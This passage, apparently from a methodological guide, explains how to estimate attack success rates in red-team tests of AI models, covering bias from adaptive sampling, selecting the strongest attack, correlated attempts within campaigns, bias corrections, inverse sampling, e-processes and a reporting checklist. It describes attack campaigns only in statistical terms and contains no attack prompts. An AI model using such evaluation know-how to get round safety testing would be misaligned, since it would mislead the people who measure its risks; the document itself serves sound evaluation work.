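A team may also use early results to decide which prompts deserve more attempts. Take a prompt with p = 0.5, and suppose that the team tries it once and tries it again only if the first attempt ends in a failure. Half of the time the record is a single harmless response, with a rate of 0. A quarter of the time it contains two failures, with a rate of 1, and a quarter of the time it contains one failure and one harmless response, with a rate of 0.5. The expected observed rate is

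0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.375.

For any p, the expected rate under this rule is p(1 + p)/2, so a prompt with a true rate of 10% appears to have a rate of 5.5% on average. Again, neither correction detects the bias. When the record has only one attempt, the leave-one-out jackknife can't be computed because removing that attempt leaves no data, and the bootstrap can only redraw the same result.

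Pooling all the attempts avoids this bias if every prompt has the same failure rate, but introduces another if the rates differ. Suppose half of a team's prompts have a failure rate of 0.1 and half have a rate of 0.9, so the average is 0.5. Under the same rule, the average of the prompts' observed rates is 0.455, while total failures divided by total attempts is 0.607 because the prompts with the higher failure rate get more of the second attempts. Resampling does not reveal the bias in either estimate.

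Statisticians study such tests as multi-armed bandit problems, named after a gambler who must choose among several slot machines while learning which pays best. Each machine is an "arm". In red teaming, an arm is an attack or a prompt and the payout is a failure. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the observed average for every arm is too low, on average, if the rule for choosing arms meets two conditions:

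- **Exploit.** If the rule would choose an arm when its observed average is low, it would also choose that arm when its average is higher and everything else is the same.
- **Independence of irrelevant options.** If the rule does not choose an arm, that arm's exact results have no effect on which of the others it chooses.

The theorem applies after a fixed number of rounds. The bias is zero only if the number of times the team tries an arm does not depend on that arm's own results. With two arms, the first condition is enough.

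The proof relies on attacks getting more attempts after a lucky start than after an unlucky one. The extra attempts tend to bring a lucky attack's observed rate back down towards its true rate, while an unlucky attack gets few further attempts, so its observed rate stays too low.

Nie and colleagues work out a small case exactly. A team tries two attacks once each, then gives a third attempt to whichever did better, choosing the first attack in a tie. If the true failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the biases are

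−½·p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂ for the first attack and −½·p₂(1 − p₂)·(1 − p₁) for the second.

With true rates of 30% and 10%, the observed rates average 28.95% and 6.85%. These averages understate the weaker attack's true rate by nearly a third, but the stronger attack's by very little. A higher true rate does not guarantee a smaller bias, however. With true rates of 90% and 80%, the biases are −3.6 and −0.8 points, respectively. Nie and colleagues explain that the bias is largest when an attack's early results substantially affect whether the rule chooses it again. That effect is weaker when the attacks' true rates are very far apart or very close together.

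They also simulated several standard rules on normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1. Greedy always chooses the arm with the highest observed average. Epsilon-greedy does the same but picks an arm at random 10% of the time. The lil' UCB rule adds a bonus for arms with few observations. With two or five arms and 8 to 40 rounds, the biases ranged from −0.25 to −0.37. The bias under greedy was still about −0.2 after 1,000 rounds, because the rule can permanently stop sampling a good arm after a few bad results. The bias under epsilon-greedy was close to zero in long experiments. In another simulation with five arms and 100 rounds, at least three of the five arms had averages below their true values in 59% to 74% of trials, depending on the rule.

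Uneven testing is less harmful when the number of attempts per request is unrelated to the results. Feng and colleagues mention adaptive allocation as one reason some requests get more attempts than others, but their simulation drew each request's number of attempts at random. With an average of 50 attempts per request, their fitted model's predictions of ASR@200 for GPT-4.1-mini missed by about 2.5 points on average. This result is reassuring about unequal sample sizes, but the simulation does not cover a team that returns to requests where an attack has already worked.

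### When the bias changes sign

Nie and colleagues' theorem covers an arm chosen before the experiment and examined after a fixed number of rounds. Shin and colleagues call the paper's title "unfortunately misleading for practitioners", who often stop early and look only at the best arm. They separate three kinds of adaptivity. Sampling a promising arm more often makes its observed average too low. Stopping sooner when results are high makes the average too high, and so does reporting an arm because its results are high. An experiment that combines all three can be biased in either direction. Shin and colleagues prove that, for lil' UCB, adaptive stopping and choice of arm can make the net bias positive.

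The three-attempt example can produce both downward and upward bias from the same data. Suppose both attacks have a true failure rate of 50%. Each attack's observed rate then averages 43.75%, which is too low, consistent with the theorem. But if the team reports whichever attack has the higher observed rate at the end, the reported figure averages 68.75%, well above the true rate.

So a team can't apply a standard upward or downward adjustment to "adaptive" results. It has to know how it allocated attempts, why it stopped and how it chose what to report. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019), a companion paper, gives conditions under which the observed average still converges to the true average as data accumulate, even when the analyst also goes back to report results from an earlier point in the experiment. Convergence is of little help to a team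 with a few dozen attempts, since these biases are usually largest in small samples.

### Reporting the strongest attack

Selecting the attack with the highest observed failure rate biases the estimate upward even if every attack gets the same number of attempts. Suppose a team tries ten attacks 20 times each, and each has a true failure rate of 10%. By chance alone, the highest of the ten observed rates averages 21%, and with a hundred such attacks it averages 30%.

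The bias is largest when the attacks are about equally good. If one of the ten had a true rate of 30% and the other nine had 10%, the highest observed rate would average 31.3%, only 1.3 points too high, because the best attack would usually also have the highest observed rate.

The textbook expansion behind the ASR@k correction requires a function with a second derivative. The maximum of two observed rates doesn't have one where the rates are equal, because it has a corner there, with only the first rate affecting the result on one side and only the second on the other. When several attacks have equal true rates, the bias is roughly proportional to 1/√n instead of 1/n, so quadrupling the attempts only halves it.

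The leave-one-out jackknife multiplies the change in the estimate by n − 1, which is correct for a bias proportional to 1/n. If the bias is proportional to 1/√n, the correction removes only about half of the bias on average. In the example with ten attacks, the corrected figure averages 15%, roughly midway between the uncorrected 21% and the true 10%.

The estimated bias behind that average is very erratic from test to test. The panel jackknife leaves out the same-numbered attempt on all ten attacks together. If one attack has the most failures, even by one, the estimated bias is exactly zero, which happens in 62% of tests. If two attacks tie with 4 failures each, never on the same-numbered attempt, then dropping any attempt leaves at least one of them with 4 failures out of 19, and the highest rate rises from 0.2000 to 0.2105. Multiplying that increase by 19 gives an estimated bias of 0.2,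 so the corrected rate is zero. A single response that creates such a tie can therefore change the reported rate from 20% to 0.

The bootstrap is less erratic, but it is also wrong. Suppose the ten attacks have 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 failures in 20 attempts each. The highest observed rate is 20%. If the team redraws each attack's attempts separately, the highest redrawn rate averages 25.3%, so the estimated bias is 5.3 points and the corrected rate is 14.7%. This estimate of the bias is too small because the bootstrap treats the observed differences between the attacks as real, when they are due entirely to chance. It redraws the leading attack's results as if its true failure rate were 20%, so that attack comes out highest more often than it would if all the attacks were equal.

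### Attempts that depend on one another

Many automated attackers and most human ones use what they learn from one response to write the next prompt. A campaign is one run of an attacker against one request, from a fresh start until the attacker stops. Attempts within a campaign are usually correlated, because an attacker that has found a weakness will probably keep exploiting it, and one that hasn't may repeat the same mistakes.

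Suppose a team runs 10 campaigns of 20 attempts, and the outcomes of any two attempts in the same campaign have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7, so the 200 attempts provide about as much information about the failure rate as 30 independent ones. At p = 0.1, the standard error of c/n is about 5.5 percentage points. A bootstrap that resamples individual attempts gives about 2.1 points, so its interval would be less than half as wide as it should be.

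If all campaigns have the same length, c/n is still unbiased, and the corrections correctly leave it unchanged. But dependence between attempts changes the variance of c/n, and the bias of a curved function of c/n depends on that variance. For the log odds of failure at p = 0.1, the approximate bias is −0.022 with 200 independent attempts and −0.149 with these 10 campaigns. A jackknife that leaves out one attempt at a time would still estimate the bias at about −0.02 and miss most of it.

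Dependence also changes the meaning of ASR@k. With independent attempts and p = 0.1, 88% of 20-attempt campaigns would contain at least one failure. If each campaign instead has its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta distribution that produces the correlation of 0.3, only 45% would. The average failure rate is 10% in both cases, but in the second the failures are concentrated in fewer campaigns.

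When an attacker learns during a campaign, the order of the attempts also matters. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of making the model fail on each of the first ten attempts and an 18% chance on each of the next ten. A new campaign that stops after ten attempts has an 18% chance of producing a failure. The exact subset estimator of ASR@10 averages 66%, because it counts every group of ten attempts equally, including groups made up mostly of late ones. It is unbiased when attempts are i.i.d., but here it estimates the result of an attack that no one could carry out, because the attacker would have to start with the skill acquired over a whole campaign.

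### What consecutive halves can do

For i.i.d. attempts, the split-sample jackknife is the weakest of the three corrections because a single split doubles the higher-order variance. Dhaene and Jochmans designed their version, which uses consecutive blocks, for serially dependent data, and Hahn and colleagues also prefer the split-sample jackknife for such data.

Suppose an attempt fails with probability 0.55 after a failure and 0.05 after a harmless response, so that 10% of attempts fail in the long run. The correlation between neighboring attempts is 0.5, and it halves with each further step apart. A team makes 20 attempts from this stable process and wants to estimate ASR@2 for two independent attempts, whose true value is 0.19. The dependence nearly triples the variance of c/n, and the bias of the plug-in estimate grows in proportion. The table shows how much of that bias each method detects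 on average.

| Method | Average estimated bias | Share of the true bias, −0.0126 |
|---|---|---|
| Split into consecutive halves | −0.0108 | 86% |
| Leave-one-out jackknife | −0.0041 | 32% |
| Bootstrap of single attempts | −0.0039 | 31% |
| Split into odd and even attempts | −0.0016 | 13% |

When neighboring attempts carry much of the same information, leaving one out changes the estimate less than it should. An odd-even split has a similar problem, because each half contains the immediate neighbors of the attempts in the other. The first and second halves of the sequence meet at only one boundary, so they are nearly independent.

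Dhaene and Jochmans also show that, among splits into non-overlapping blocks, two equal halves leave the smallest higher-order bias. They tested the method on a simulated yes-or-no outcome that depended on its own previous value, with 500 units and a true coefficient of 0.5. With 12 periods, the correction reduced the bias from −0.243 to 0.046 and raised the coverage of a nominal 95% confidence interval from zero to 82%. With six periods, the bias went from −0.531 to 0.315 and coverage was only 8%. Halves of three observations were too short for the method to work well, so splitting a short red-team campaign may also give poor results.

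### The jackknife and the block bootstrap compared

The bootstrap can also allow for dependence if it redraws blocks of consecutive observations instead of single ones. *Jackknife Inference for Fixed Effects Models* (Higgins, 2026) compares a block bootstrap with the split-sample jackknife, and extends the jackknife to give confidence intervals as well as corrected estimates. In the simplest version, the half-width of the interval is half the difference between the two half-sample estimates, multiplied by a critical value from the t-distribution with one degree of freedom. For a 95% interval, that value is 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96, because a single difference gives so little information about the variability of the estimate.

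In one simulation, the explanatory variable recorded whether a unit's previous outcome was positive, and its true coefficient was 0.5. The next table shows the results for 100 units over 10 periods. The "more groups" version adds the differences between five groups of units to its estimate of the standard error. The bandwidth of the analytical correction sets how many periods of dependence it allows for.

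| Method | Bias | Standard error | Coverage | Interval length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −0.170 | 0.079 | 41% | 0.30 |
| Split jackknife, two halves | 0.015 | 0.096 | 95% | 2.12 |
| Split jackknife, more groups | 0.015 | 0.096 | 93% | 0.42 |
| Analytical, bandwidth 1 | −0.045 | 0.080 | 90% | 0.30 |
| Analytical, bandwidth 5 | −0.174 | 0.082 | 40% | 0.30 |
| Block bootstrap, blocks of 1 | −0.170 | 0.079 | 71% | 0.41 |
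| Block bootstrap, blocks of 2 | −0.050 | 0.089 | 99% | 0.51 |
| Block bootstrap, blocks of 5 | −0.017 | 0.102 | 91% | 0.34 |

With blocks of one observation, the bootstrap removed almost none of the bias, for the same reason that redrawing single attempts fails in a red-team campaign. With blocks of five, it did nearly as well as the jackknife. But the block length is hard to choose. Even with 1,000 units and 80 periods, coverage was 25% for blocks of one, 90% for blocks of two and 97% for blocks of five, while all the jackknife versions were within half a percentage point of 95%. The jackknife doesn't require choosing a block length, although its simplest interval is about seven times as long as the uncorrected one in the smaller panel.

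These results are good evidence for splitting a long, stable record from many units, but they don't carry over to one short campaign. If a campaign has 2 failures in 20 attempts, Higgins's simplest interval for the failure rate depends on whether both failures fall in the same half. With one in each half, the two rates are equal and the interval is the single point 10%. With both in the same half, it is 10% plus or minus 127 percentage points.

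### Why a learning attacker defeats the split

The split-sample jackknife treats any gap between the full-sample estimate and the average of the half-sample estimates as an effect of sample size. Fernández-Val and Weidner explain that this requires a stationary process, one whose statistical behavior does not change over time, so that both halves have the same expected bias. Stationarity permits dependence between neighboring attempts but not a trend.

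Dhaene and Jochmans acknowledge that this restriction rules out time trends and may be unrealistic in some applications. It also requires the process to have reached its long-run behavior before the record begins, whereas a campaign begins with an attacker who has learned nothing. *Fixed Effects Binary Choice Models* (2019) notes that analytical corrections don't need this extra condition, which excludes trends and sudden breaks in the explanatory variables. The split-sample correction in *Bias Correction and Inference for Panel Quantile Regression* also assumes that observations are identically distributed over time.

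The attacker whose failure rate rises from 2% in the first half of a campaign to 18% in the second has an average rate of 10%. Applying the ASR@2 formula to this average gives the target value, 0.19. If we assume for simplicity that the attempts are otherwise independent, the plug-in estimate from 20 attempts has a true bias of −0.0042. The split-sample jackknife estimates this bias as minus one quarter of the squared difference between the two halves' rates. The change in the attacker's rate adds an average of 0.16²/4, or 0.0064, to the size of the bias estimate, so it averages −0.0106, about two and a half times the true bias.

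With more data, the error grows relative to the true bias. With 200 attempts, half at each rate, the true bias is a tenth as large, but the part of the estimated bias caused by learning is still 0.0064, so the estimated bias is 16 times the true one. For ASR@10, in a sample so large that there is practically no bias to correct, the full-sample estimate is 0.651 and the two half-sample estimates are 0.183 and 0.863, which average 0.523. The split-sample jackknife treats the difference as a bias of −0.129 and wrongly raises the estimate to 0.780.

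The leave-one-out jackknife handles this kind of drift well. For ASR@2, its average estimate of the bias is only about 8% too large, whether the team makes 20 attempts or 200. Splitting the attempts into odd and even would also avoid most of the problem, because both halves would contain early and late attempts. *Binary Response Models for Heterogeneous Panel Data with Interactive Fixed Effects* (2020) splits time periods this way to allow for gradual change. But both methods detect only a small part of the bias when neighboring attempts are correlated, and a learning attacker usually produces correlation along with drift.

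Stopping at the first failure makes consecutive halves even less comparable. The only failure is then the last attempt, so the first half of every record with at least two attempts has no failures. If the attacker succeeds on the tenth attempt, the two halves have failure rates of 0 and 20%, and the split-sample jackknife raises the estimate of ASR@10 from 0.651 to 0.856. The difference between the halves comes from the stopping rule and would appear even if the attacker had learned nothing.

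A team could try to check for drift before using the split. *Individual and Time Effects in Nonlinear Panel Models with Large N, T* (2013) notes that stationarity can be tested because it implies that the two halves of a large sample should give the same estimate. Dhaene and Jochmans develop formal tests of whether their correction is valid. In 10 campaigns of 20 attempts each, the attacker in this example would produce about 2 failures in the first halves and 18 in the second, which would be hard to overlook. In a single campaign with 2 failures, both would land in the same half almost half the time by chance, so the team could not tell a learning attacker from an unlucky split.

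## Estimating failure rates from adaptive attackers

When an attacker learns during a campaign, the chance of a failure changes between attempts, so there is no single failure rate per attempt. The quantity to estimate is the probability that a stated attacker with a stated budget makes the model fail at least once on a request, because this probability is fixed for the campaign as a whole.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining the quantity to be estimated with a probabilistic threat model that specifies what counts as a harmful output, which requests are of interest and how often each arises, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. Kaur adds that a measured harm rate depends on the attack procedure, scoring rule and sampling protocol as well as the model. For example, an estimate for a contractor with 20 attempts gives little idea of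 what an expert could do in a week.

The methods below appear roughly in order of preference. The worked cases are invented, and apply general statistics to red teaming.

### Run whole campaigns from fresh starts

Suppose a team runs 12 campaigns of up to 20 attempts each against one request, and 3 of the campaigns succeed. The estimated probability that a campaign succeeds is 25%, and the exact interval is 5% to 57%. This interval is valid regardless of how the attacker chose prompts within each campaign or how strongly those attempts depended on one another. It requires only that the campaigns be independent and have the same probability of success.

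Stopping a campaign at its first failure badly biases c/n, but it doesn't bias the fraction of campaigns that succeed, because a campaign counts as a success once it has produced one failure.

Kaur treats campaigns as independent if each has a new operator or random seed and nothing carries over from earlier ones. An automated attacker meets this condition if the team clears its memory between campaigns. Human attackers remember what worked last time, so each campaign needs a new person. Kaur warns that counting the prompts within a campaign as separate trials is the most likely way to misuse the method in the evaluator's favor.

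The usual bias corrections work again when campaigns are the resampling unit. For the probability that at least one of three independent attackers succeeds, the plug-in estimate is 1 − 0.75³, or 57.8%. The exact subset estimator gives 61.8%, and a jackknife that drops one campaign at a time gives 61.7%. The bootstrap interval is still unreliable with so few campaigns. For the success rate of a single campaign, it is 0 to 50%, which includes zero even though three campaigns succeeded.

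The same campaigns can be used to estimate how the probability of success depends on the attempt budget. If the three successful campaigns had their first failures on attempts 4, 11 and 17, the estimated probability of success is 1/12 for a budget of 5 attempts, 2/12 for 12 attempts and 3/12 for 20. Unlike the exact subset estimator applied to single attempts, this method keeps the attempts in order, so its estimates for small budgets don't reflect skills the attacker acquired later. It assumes that an attacker with 5 attempts would start the same way as one with 20.

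The main drawback is the number of attempts required. The 12 campaigns use up to 240 attempts and still leave an interval 52 points wide. Halving that width takes about four times as many campaigns. For example, 12 successes in 48 give an interval of 14% to 40%. But a campaign can provide much more evidence than a single prompt. The attack in Kaur's example succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. If an unsafe model would respond harmfully to 0.1% of a fixed set of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%, one failed campaign is as strong evidence that a model is acceptable as about 4,400 harmless responses to those prompts.

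If a team runs one campaign on each of many requests, the share of campaigns that succeed is an unbiased estimate of the average success probability over those requests. This works only if the attacker carries nothing over from one request to the next. If the attacker does carry something over, the whole pass through the requests is one campaign.

### Fix the budget or the number of failures

Sometimes a team wants a failure rate per attempt, for instance when it keeps resending one fixed prompt. The easiest way to avoid stopping bias is to set the number of attempts in advance and continue after the first failure. At p = 0.1, a test that stops at its first failure or after 20 attempts uses 8.8 attempts on average, so making all 20 takes about 11 more.

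The alternative is inverse sampling, which J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1945. The team chooses a number of failures, r, and keeps testing until it has seen that many. If this takes T attempts, the estimate is

(r − 1)/(T − 1).

Suppose a test stops at the third failure (r = 3), which comes on attempt 25. The other 2 failures are equally likely to be anywhere among the first 24 attempts, so the probability that the first attempt was a failure is 2/24. Averaged over all possible tests, this probability must equal p, because the first attempt always has probability p of being a failure. So 2/24, or 8.3%, is an unbiased estimate of p. The observed rate, r/T = 3/25, is biased upward. When p = 0.1 and r = 3, r/T averages 13.9%.

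The formula doesn't work when r = 1, because the numerator is zero. No other formula helps. If the estimate after T attempts is g(T), its average over all tests is

g(1)·p + g(2)·p(1 − p) + g(3)·p(1 − p)² + …

This equals p for every p only if g(1) is 1 and every other value of g is 0. Lengyel points out in *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter* that the only unbiased estimate is therefore 1 if the first attempt is a failure and 0 otherwise. A team whose first failure came on attempt 2 would report a rate of zero, and so would a team that needed 200 attempts.

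Lengyel also gives an unbiased formula for ASR@k under inverse sampling, which is equivalent to dropping the final failure and applying the exact subset estimator to the remaining attempts. In the example, that leaves 2 failures in 24 attempts, for an estimated ASR@10 of 67%. If k is T or more, the estimate is 1. With r = 1, the formula gives 1 if the first failure came within k attempts and 0 otherwise, which is the yes-or-no result of a campaign with a budget of k. Stopping at the first failure is therefore fine for estimating ASR@k from many campaigns, though useless for estimating p.

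Haldane was interested in rare events, for which a fixed sample size gives an error that is large compared with p. Inverse sampling keeps the relative error roughly constant. *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling* (Mendo, 2010) cites a proof that for r of 3 or more, the mean squared error divided by p² is always below 1/(r − 2). The next table gives the resulting limit on the standard error and the average number of attempts required, r/p.

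| Failures to wait for, r | Standard error, as a share of p | Average attempts if p = 10% | Average attempts if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | below 100% | 30 | 300 |
| 6 | below 50% | 60 | 600 |
| 11 | below 33% | 110 | 1,100 |
| 27 | below 20% | 270 | 2,700 |

Such a test could run indefinitely against a well-defended model. Chen (2008), in *A Theory of Truncated Inverse Sampling*, studies a practical version that also stops at a maximum number of attempts. The reasoning about the first attempt still applies. If the test reaches its limit of n attempts with c failures, fewer than r, the unbiased estimate is c/n. If the r-th failure ends the test at attempt T, the estimate is (r − 1)/(T − 1).

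All of this assumes independent attempts with a constant failure rate, so if the attacker learns between attempts, it applies to whole campaigns but not to individual attempts. A team could run campaigns until four have succeeded and, if that takes 15 campaigns, estimate a campaign's success probability as 3/14, or 21%.

### Measure the chosen attack on fresh attempts

Reporting the highest observed failure rate biases the estimate upward, so a team should choose the attack using one set of results and then estimate the failure rate from new attempts with that attack. Nie and colleagues make the same recommendation for adaptive data in general, noting that an analyst who can collect more data can get unbiased estimates from a fresh, non-adaptive sample.

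In the earlier example of ten attacks, each with a true failure rate of 10%, the highest observed rate averaged 21%. If the team then made 100 fresh attempts with the leading attack, the failure rate in those attempts would average 10%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

Splitting the data helps when a team selects the most successful attack, because the lucky results that lead to an attack's selection also raise its score. Scoring the selected attack on fresh attempts, which are independent of that luck, removes this bias. But using a split to correct the bias of ASR@k adds variance, because it gives a noisy estimate of a small bias that the leave-one-out jackknife can estimate better from the same data.

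If the total number of attempts is fixed, reserving some to measure the chosen attack leaves fewer for choosing it. Suppose a team has 200 attempts and ten attacks, one with a true rate of 30% and nine with 10%. If it uses all 200 to compare the attacks, it picks the strongest one 78% of the time. If it reserves 100 for measurement, this falls to 58%. The resulting estimate is unbiased for the chosen attack, but that attack's true rate averages 21.5%, well below the strongest attack's 30%. It is therefore better to run the full comparison and then measure the chosen attack with additional, fresh attempts.

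Fresh attempts are also the right way to check a prompt that an expert found after a long search. If the prompt causes a failure in 31 of 50 new conversations, its failure rate is about 62%, with a Wilson interval of 48% to 74%. This rate measures how reliably the prompt works once someone has it. Estimating the chance that another expert would find such a prompt requires new campaigns.

When new attempts are impossible, some corrections can be applied to the original record. Nie and colleagues' method adjusts the likelihood for how the data led to each choice, and they report that it reduced bias and error in experiments. *Unbiased Estimation Following Selection for Bernoulli Populations* (Sanchez, 1989) gives a general way to construct unbiased estimates after a sequential experiment that compares several success rates. Such methods generally need an exact account of how the experimenter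 chose what to try next, which a human attacker can rarely provide.

### Reweight by recorded probabilities

An automated attacker that chooses prompts at random can record the probability of each choice. The team can then correct for uneven sampling by giving more weight to results from prompts the attacker was unlikely to choose.

Suppose the model fails on prompt A at a rate of 0.9 and on prompt B at a rate of 0.1, and the team wants the average of the two rates, 0.5. If the attacker chooses A with probability 0.8 and B otherwise, the model fails on 74% of attempts on average. The team can correct for this by scoring each failure as 1 divided by twice the probability of choosing that prompt, which is 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B, and each harmless response as zero. The average score is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.5.

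The correction stays unbiased even if the attacker changes the selection probabilities after every result, provided the team fixes the number of attempts and every prompt always has some chance of being selected. An attacker that always picks the prompt that currently ranks highest breaks the second condition because it gives the other prompts no chance. How much variance the correction adds depends heavily on the selection probabilities.

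| Probability of choosing A | Unweighted failure rate | Reweighted average | Variance per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 11.03 |

Giving more attempts to the prompt that fails more often makes the estimate more precise than splitting them evenly. The estimate is much less precise when that prompt gets very few attempts. In the last row, the standard error after 100 attempts is 33 points, compared with 5 points under even sampling.

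In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) use reweighting to estimate a model's average accuracy on a fixed set of questions. They predict each answer from earlier models' results and reweight only the difference between the prediction and the outcome, which lowers the variance when the predictions are good. Their intervals narrow more slowly when the predictions are poor or when the sampling rule gives some questions a very small chance of being chosen. In some of their experiments, choosing questions uniformly at random did better than their more elaborate rules.

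### Test while the results come in

If a team can't commit to a stopping rule, it can use a method that remains valid whenever the team stops, such as an e-process. Ordinary tests don't have this property. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) reports a simulation in which the true rate was 50% and an analyst tested whether it differed from 50% after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 observations. At least one of the five tests gave a false alarm in 16.5% of runs, although each had a nominal error rate of 5%. An e-process gave false alarms in 3.1% of runs.

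An e-process works like a series of bets against a hypothesis. Suppose a team wants to show that an attacker's campaigns succeed more than 5% of the time. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the true rate is 20%:

1. When a campaign succeeds, multiply the stake by 0.20/0.05, which is 4.
2. When a campaign does not succeed, multiply it by 0.80/0.95, which is 0.842.
3. If the stake ever reaches 20, reject the hypothesis that the rate is 5% or less.

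If the true rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. At lower rates it shrinks on average. Ville's inequality, given in *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), makes this a test. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The team can therefore look at the results after every campaign and stop or continue for any reason.

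Suppose campaigns 4, 8 and 12 succeed. After 12 campaigns the stake is 13.6, which is too low to reject. If the 13th also succeeds, the stake rises to 54.5 and the team can reject. A conventional test planned for exactly 12 campaigns would have rejected with the first three successes, with a p-value of 0.02. The team needs stronger evidence than that because it kept the option to continue.

The same approach can produce intervals. A simple version from Herbert Robbins keeps every p for which the probability of the observed count is more than 0.05/(n + 1). For 3 successes in 12 campaigns, the interval is 3% to 66%, compared with 5% to 57% for the exact interval, which requires a fixed number of campaigns. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a bound of this type to decide when to stop sampling a model's answers. Its printed formula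 gives a bound slightly too narrow to hold at every sample size when the true rate is 50%, so Robbins's version is safer.

Betting on single attempts is also valid, but it tests the different hypothesis that no attempt, given everything before it, had more than a 5% chance of causing a failure. Rejecting this hypothesis shows that at least one attempt had a higher chance. To test the success rate of campaigns, the team has to bet on whole campaigns. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how AI models read financial charts, similarly bets on independent episodes because results within an episode depend on one another.

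Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, build a complete audit on e-processes. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of use and on which the system's average score is below a threshold. The auditor can choose groups in light of earlier results, and tests two hypotheses:

- **The model's null hypothesis:** no failure mode exists. Rejecting it shows that the system has at least one.
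- **The auditor's null hypothesis:** by a set number of observations, the auditor will be testing only groups that fall below the threshold. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

No valid test can do better than chance at declaring a pass before that set number, because an auditor who is about to find a failure mode can have the same record as one who never will. Formally, a pass shows only that at least one group tested from that point on met the threshold. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the set number grows, but only if the auditor is certain to find a failure mode eventually whenever one exists.

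One experiment simulated a system's accuracy on 448 science questions and gave it a weakness in chemistry. The passing threshold was 85% accuracy, and in the most severe case the system's chemistry accuracy was 25% to 40%. Adaptive auditors found the weakness much more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan, who often passed the flawed system. The most successful procedure continually re-estimated the failure rate and spread its bets over different possible starting points, since an auditor may need time to find a weakness. An auditor who already knew the weakness was in chemistry needed only 15 to 25 observations.

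The other main experiment used real labels from a system that extracts social information from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weaker categories, and the same procedure again needed the fewest observations among those without prior knowledge. Both experiments measured accuracy with automated auditors, so it is unclear how well the approach would work for people trying to elicit harmful output. Zhou and colleagues also note that when auditors write their own test cases, the group they expose may be too rare to meet the definition of a failure mode.

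Adaptive sampling seeks out difficult cases, so it can't support conclusions about average performance when the attacker's choices follow no recorded rule. The claim that it can never support them is too broad. Hsu and Shekhar can estimate average accuracy from adaptive samples because they know the probability of every choice.

### The Bayesian position on stopping rules

A Bayesian can object that much of this trouble comes from judging estimates by what would have happened in other tests. Suppose a team sees 3 failures in 25 attempts, the last of them on attempt 25, and let p be the failure rate. If the team planned 25 attempts, the probability of 3 failures is 2,300·p³(1 − p)²². If it planned to stop at the third failure, the probability of stopping on attempt 25 is 276·p³(1 − p)²². These differ only by a constant factor, which cancels in the posterior, the updated distribution for p.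 With a uniform prior, the 95% interval is therefore 4% to 30% under either plan. The exact frequentist 95% intervals depend on the plan: 2.5% to 31.2% for a fixed 25 attempts and 2.5% to 27.0% for stopping at the third failure.

This is an advantage when nobody recorded the stopping rule, and it applies to any rule that depends only on the recorded results. It doesn't apply if the team stopped because of something outside the record, such as a colleague's failed attacks on the same model.

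The posterior still depends on the prior. For 3 failures in 25 attempts, a uniform prior gives a posterior mean of 14.8%, while a prior with a mean of 1% and the weight of 100 earlier attempts gives 3.2%. A Bayesian estimate can also be biased in the ordinary sense. If a team stops at the first failure and the true failure rate is 10%, the posterior mean under a uniform prior averages 27% over repeated tests, compared with 25.6% for the raw rate. The posterior is well calibrated across models whose failure rates follow the prior, but the failure rates of well-defended models aren't spread evenly from 0 to 100%, as a uniform prior assumes.

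The prior also determines how well the analysis corrects for selecting the most successful attack. If the best of ten attacks produces 4 failures in 20 attempts, a separate uniform prior for each attack gives it an estimated failure rate of 22.7%, with no correction for selection. A shared prior with a mean of 10% and the weight of 20 attempts lowers the estimate to 15%.

The model of the attempts matters even more. Suppose the learning attacker's failure rate rises from 2% to 18% halfway through a campaign. A Bayesian who treats the attempts as i.i.d. will estimate ASR@10 at 65% with enough data, far above the true ASR@10 of 18%. Treating whole campaigns as the observations avoids this error. With a uniform prior, 3 successes in 12 campaigns give an interval of 9% to 54%, close to the exact interval.

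### What to report

Kaur proposes a 22-field template for reporting a red-team test that found no failures. For an adaptive test, a shorter list covers most of what a reader needs to interpret the result:

- The attacker's identity, tools and access, and anything it carried over between campaigns.
- The maximum budget, the stopping rule, and whether the team set them before testing.
- The number of campaigns started and the number that succeeded, including abandoned ones, with the attempt on which each first failure occurred.
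- How the attacker chose what to try next, with the probabilities if the choice was random.
- Every attack tried, how the team chose the one it reports, and the results on fresh attempts.
- The judge's error rates for each attack and model.
- The estimator, the interval and the resampling unit.
- If no campaign succeeded, how often the same attacker succeeds against a model known to be vulnerable.
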